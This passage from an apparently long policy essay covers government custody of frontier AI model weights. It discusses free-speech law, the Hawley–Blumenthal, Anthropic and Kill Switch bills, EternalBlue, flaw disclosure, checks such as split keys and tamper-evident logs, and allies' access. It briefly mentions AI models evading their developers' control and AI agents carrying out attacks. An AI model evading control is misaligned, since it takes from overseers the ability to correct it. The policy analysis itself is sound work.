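Mark and Scher also report the opposing view, that nobody can separate a language model's function from its expression because its function is to produce expression. Illegibility alone is a poor test, because the First Amendment protects digital films, which are also long strings of numbers that people can't read without a machine. A better distinction is that weights, unlike a film file, contain no particular message until someone asks a question.

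Even if model weights are not protected as speech, Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model as the users' own speech. Readers also have a right to receive information. A custodian who switched off a popular model would therefore affect the speech of millions. No court has tested the paper's main argument. Scher works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt dangerous AI development.

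The outcome may depend on how the government designs the control. To ban a publication in advance, it normally has to show that the publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. A licensing system is easier to defend if it has clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, and if the government has to justify each refusal. A custodian who applied a secret threshold, or could withhold a key for any reason, would have trouble meeting the requirement for clear standards.

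Rules about guards, locks and approved buildings would probably survive a court challenge more easily than rules about what a model may say. Mark and Scher point to a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government ban training for designated terrorist groups without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. They think the same reasoning could support content rules against helping people make biological weapons. But they also think some courts may find the danger of AI escaping human control too abstract.

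### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September of that year. It covers systems whose training used more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use would have to join a testing programme at the Energy Department and hand over any of the following that the energy secretary needed for the programme and asked for:

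- the model's weights
- the underlying code
- the training data
- the software that runs the model
- detailed information about its design and training

A developer that refused would be fined at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit, and could not release the system. The minimum fine would be less than 4% of daily revenue for a firm that makes $10 billion a year, so the ban on release is the stronger threat.

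The department would run classified tests with skilled attackers and give each participant a formal report on the risks it found. That would be better than a secret verdict from the NSA. But the ban applies only to developers that don't cooperate, so a firm that cooperated could still release a model that did badly in every test.

The bill would give the government a copy of the weights and leave the firm with its own. It sets no rules on how the department must guard its copy, when the copy must be deleted, or whether the department's laboratories may use the model for other work. The last gap matters because those laboratories design nuclear weapons and already use frontier models in their research, so they would have good reasons to keep a model after the tests were over.

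Nationalisation appears only as an option for the programme to study. If superintelligence seemed likely, officials would have to propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Senator Bernie Sanders argues that the public should own a half stake in the largest AI companies. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposes both full nationalisation and partial stakes, because officials would end up deciding which firms and technical methods deserve support. A custodian that held several firms' weights could have similar influence if it released one firm's model faster than another's.

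### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic prefers to leave the weights with the firms and give courts the power to halt a model. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, June 2026) suggests that an agency might have to sue before it could restrict a model, and might be allowed to act only on specific violations rather than its own opinion of the risk. In emergencies, a temporary order could take effect at once and lapse unless a court upheld it.

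The company then gave members of Congress a draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report that relays Politico's account from 16 October, describes the conditions for blocking a model's release or use:

- There is a foreseeable and imminent risk that the model will cause losses above $1 billion, or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt.
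- The risk comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department asks for the order, and a federal district judge in Washington grants it.

No other department or official could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. Outside evaluators would examine the firms and report any imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The firms could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws.

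Anthropic had an interest in these limits because the government had forced its best models offline four months earlier. Under the reported terms, the Commerce Department would have needed to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent, but officials had not publicly disclosed a specific threat.

A judge is a useful check on political favouritism, but the judge would depend heavily on the department's evidence. If that evidence came from a classified test, the firm might need lawyers and engineers with security clearances to contest it. The high threshold also leaves out serious but smaller dangers, such as a model that could help someone kill 20 people.

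Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* criticises the evaluators' conflict of interest. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on frontier AI oversight.

### Where the bills stand

Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a firm to slow or shut down an AI system after an incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The department could fine a firm up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Incidents during structured testing wouldn't count, so the bill might not cover the July breach of Hugging Face, which began in an internal test.

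| Bill | What the government receives | Who could stop a model | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Weights, code and training data on request | Nobody on the strength of a bad test result | In a Senate committee |
| Anthropic's draft | Reports and evaluators' warnings | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Not introduced, as far as is publicly known |
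| AI Kill Switch Act | Incident reports | The Homeland Security Department | In a House committee |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill had not advanced since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee as of June 2026, according to LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*. In September, the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote, citing recent attacks by AI agents (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). No vote appears to have followed. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, but the senators could reintroduce it.

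On 5 November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described Anthropic's proposal as an early, private draft and one of several under discussion.

The Democrats won both chambers in November's elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes there, so the Democrats would need votes from at least four Republicans. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* adds that President Trump can veto any bill that passes and that his administration has opposed binding safety rules.

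### EternalBlue

A custodian can also lose what it holds. The National Security Agency had an attack program called EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in how Microsoft Windows shares files. The agency reportedly used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft, because a fix would have made the program useless. Somebody then obtained a copy, and the public still doesn't know how.

Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA. A group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypted people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, where the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments later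 blamed North Korea.

The victims shared the blame with the NSA, since they had had two months to install Microsoft's repair. Stolen model weights are more worrying because a developer can't do anything to stop them from working, whereas Microsoft could fix the flaw and make the stolen program less useful every day.

A custodian may also collect models from several firms in one place. Suppose each of five firms has a 5% chance of having its weights stolen in a year, and the government's vault has an independent 1% chance of a break-in. The extra copy raises the risk to each firm's model only from 5% to about 6%, but it also creates a 1% chance that a thief gets all five models at once.

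### When to reveal a software flaw

The NSA's duties conflict because it protects American computers and breaks into foreign ones, and both often run the same software. Telling the maker about a flaw makes everyone who uses the software safer, including the NSA's targets. The agency can instead keep the flaw secret and use it to spy, but criminals or another state may find it too.

The government has a procedure for such decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published the current rules in November 2017, six months after WannaCry:

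1. An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the software's maker submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies on a review board, including the CIA and the departments of Homeland Security, Commerce, State and Energy.
3. The agencies consider how widely people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, whether others are likely to find the flaw, and how useful it is for spying.
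4. If they can't agree, the board votes. An agency that objects can take the dispute to more senior officials.
5. If the government keeps the flaw secret, the board reconsiders the decision every year.

This is better than leaving the choice to the NSA alone, but no company or member of the public has a seat on the board, and some flaws are exempt because of agreements with foreign partners or contractors. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023 but did not publish how many it kept, so outsiders can't tell how the board usually decides.

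AI could overwhelm this process. If a model found 1,000 serious flaws a month and the board spent 15 minutes on each, it would have to meet for 250 hours a month. The board could let another model sort the flaws, or it could disclose all of them except a short list that an agency asked to keep secret. The second approach is safer because, if the board fell behind, the flaws it hadn't reviewed would be disclosed and repaired instead of stockpiled.

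The process also covers individual flaws, not the models that find them. If the NSA delays the release of a model that is good at finding flaws, it also delays the repairs defenders would have made with it, including repairs to flaws the agency may be using. This is a problem even without bad faith, since an official who thinks the model is dangerous would make the same decision as one who wants to protect a spying operation. The agency that attacks foreign networks should therefore not decide on releases, although the agency that does will probably need its expertise.

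### One executive with the strongest models

A leader who wants to abuse power normally needs many people to cooperate. People have to read intercepted messages, write attack software and compile lists of opponents, and any of them can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. A sufficiently capable model could let a small staff do much of this work. While a private firm runs the model, the firm's engineers, filters and contracts are another obstacle to abuse. If the executive branch holds the weights, it can train the model not to refuse, without the firm's cooperation.

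If the firm keeps the weights, its leaders pose a similar danger. The most useful checks would therefore apply to whoever can run the strongest model.

One check, which works only on sealed machines, is to divide the key so that the executive branch can't use it without a share held outside the branch. Congress probably can't hold that share, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that neither chamber may block an executive decision except by passing a law. A judge or the firm could. If the agency, a court and the firm each held a share and any two were enough, the government would have to convince a judge if the firm refused.

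Courts could also approve sensitive uses in advance, such as searching Americans' private messages. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has approved secret surveillance since 1978, usually after hearing only from the government. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the government's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. A court reviewing uses of AI would need its own technical experts and someone to argue against the government.

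Congress can demand documents, question officials and withhold money. According to Lau and colleagues, incoming Democratic committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to the industry. Such oversight is usually too slow to prevent a particular misuse, and it depends on Congress knowing that the model exists and what the government does with it.

Outside auditors could inspect the custodian more regularly. Anthropic's framework would require a developer's evaluators to have no financial interest in the firm, see unredacted reports and publish their disagreements. The same rules would suit a government custodian's auditors. These auditors should also be hard to fire. President Trump fired more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, and the custodian's auditors would be just as vulnerable if the president could remove them.

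All of these overseers need reliable records of use. The machine that runs the model can log who made each request, when, for what purpose and under whose authority. It can add to each entry a cryptographic fingerprint of the entry before it, so that the fingerprints no longer match if someone alters or deletes an old entry. A dishonest custodian could still rebuild the whole chain, so the machine has to send the latest fingerprint regularly to a court or an auditor. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the requests, so even a secret programme could share it. The log can't record the use of an unauthorised copy on another machine.

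### Allies that depend on an American key

American courts and elections offer little protection to people in other countries. When the US government forced Fable and Mythos offline in June 2026, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). The paper, by two academics at the University of Surrey in England, has not been peer reviewed. They argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence, so a country that depends on a foreign model has a growing security problem. They don't think the danger is urgent yet, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic mistakes such as missing updates and default passwords.

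American custody could make this dependence worse. A firm that cuts off a foreign customer loses money and usually wants to restore service quickly, while a security agency loses no revenue and may have other demands to make of the ally. But governments can negotiate a treaty about access, which might protect an ally better than a company's terms of service.

Most allies can't solve the problem by training their own frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of the leading models grows 2 to 3.5 times each year, and that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI. At those rates, if a leading model costs $500 million today, a leading model in three years would cost between $4 billion and $21 billion.

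They recommend combining several cheaper measures. A country can run models in its own data centres, keep control of its own data, share projects with its neighbours, train specialists and improve its basic security. It can also negotiate guarantees of access and keep an open-weight model in reserve.

The best open-weight models are now useful but still weaker than the best closed ones. In July 2026, the British and American testing institutes assessed Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot AI. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less from them. Kimi K3 could be a reasonable backup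 for a defender who has lost access to a better model, but a Chinese model may be politically unacceptable to an American ally.

A copy of an American model in an ally's data centre would help the ally only if it could keep the model running. If every restart needed a key from Washington, the ally would house the model and pay for its electricity but have little more control than before. NATO countries were in a similar position when their aircraft carried American nuclear weapons secured by coded locks.

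An access agreement could give the ally permission for 90 days at a time, renewing automatically unless the United States objects. If it objected, the ally would have up to 90 days to move its hospitals and security services to another model. The United States would want an exception for an ally that misused the model or exposed the weights to theft, and the ally would want someone other than the American government to decide when that exception applied.
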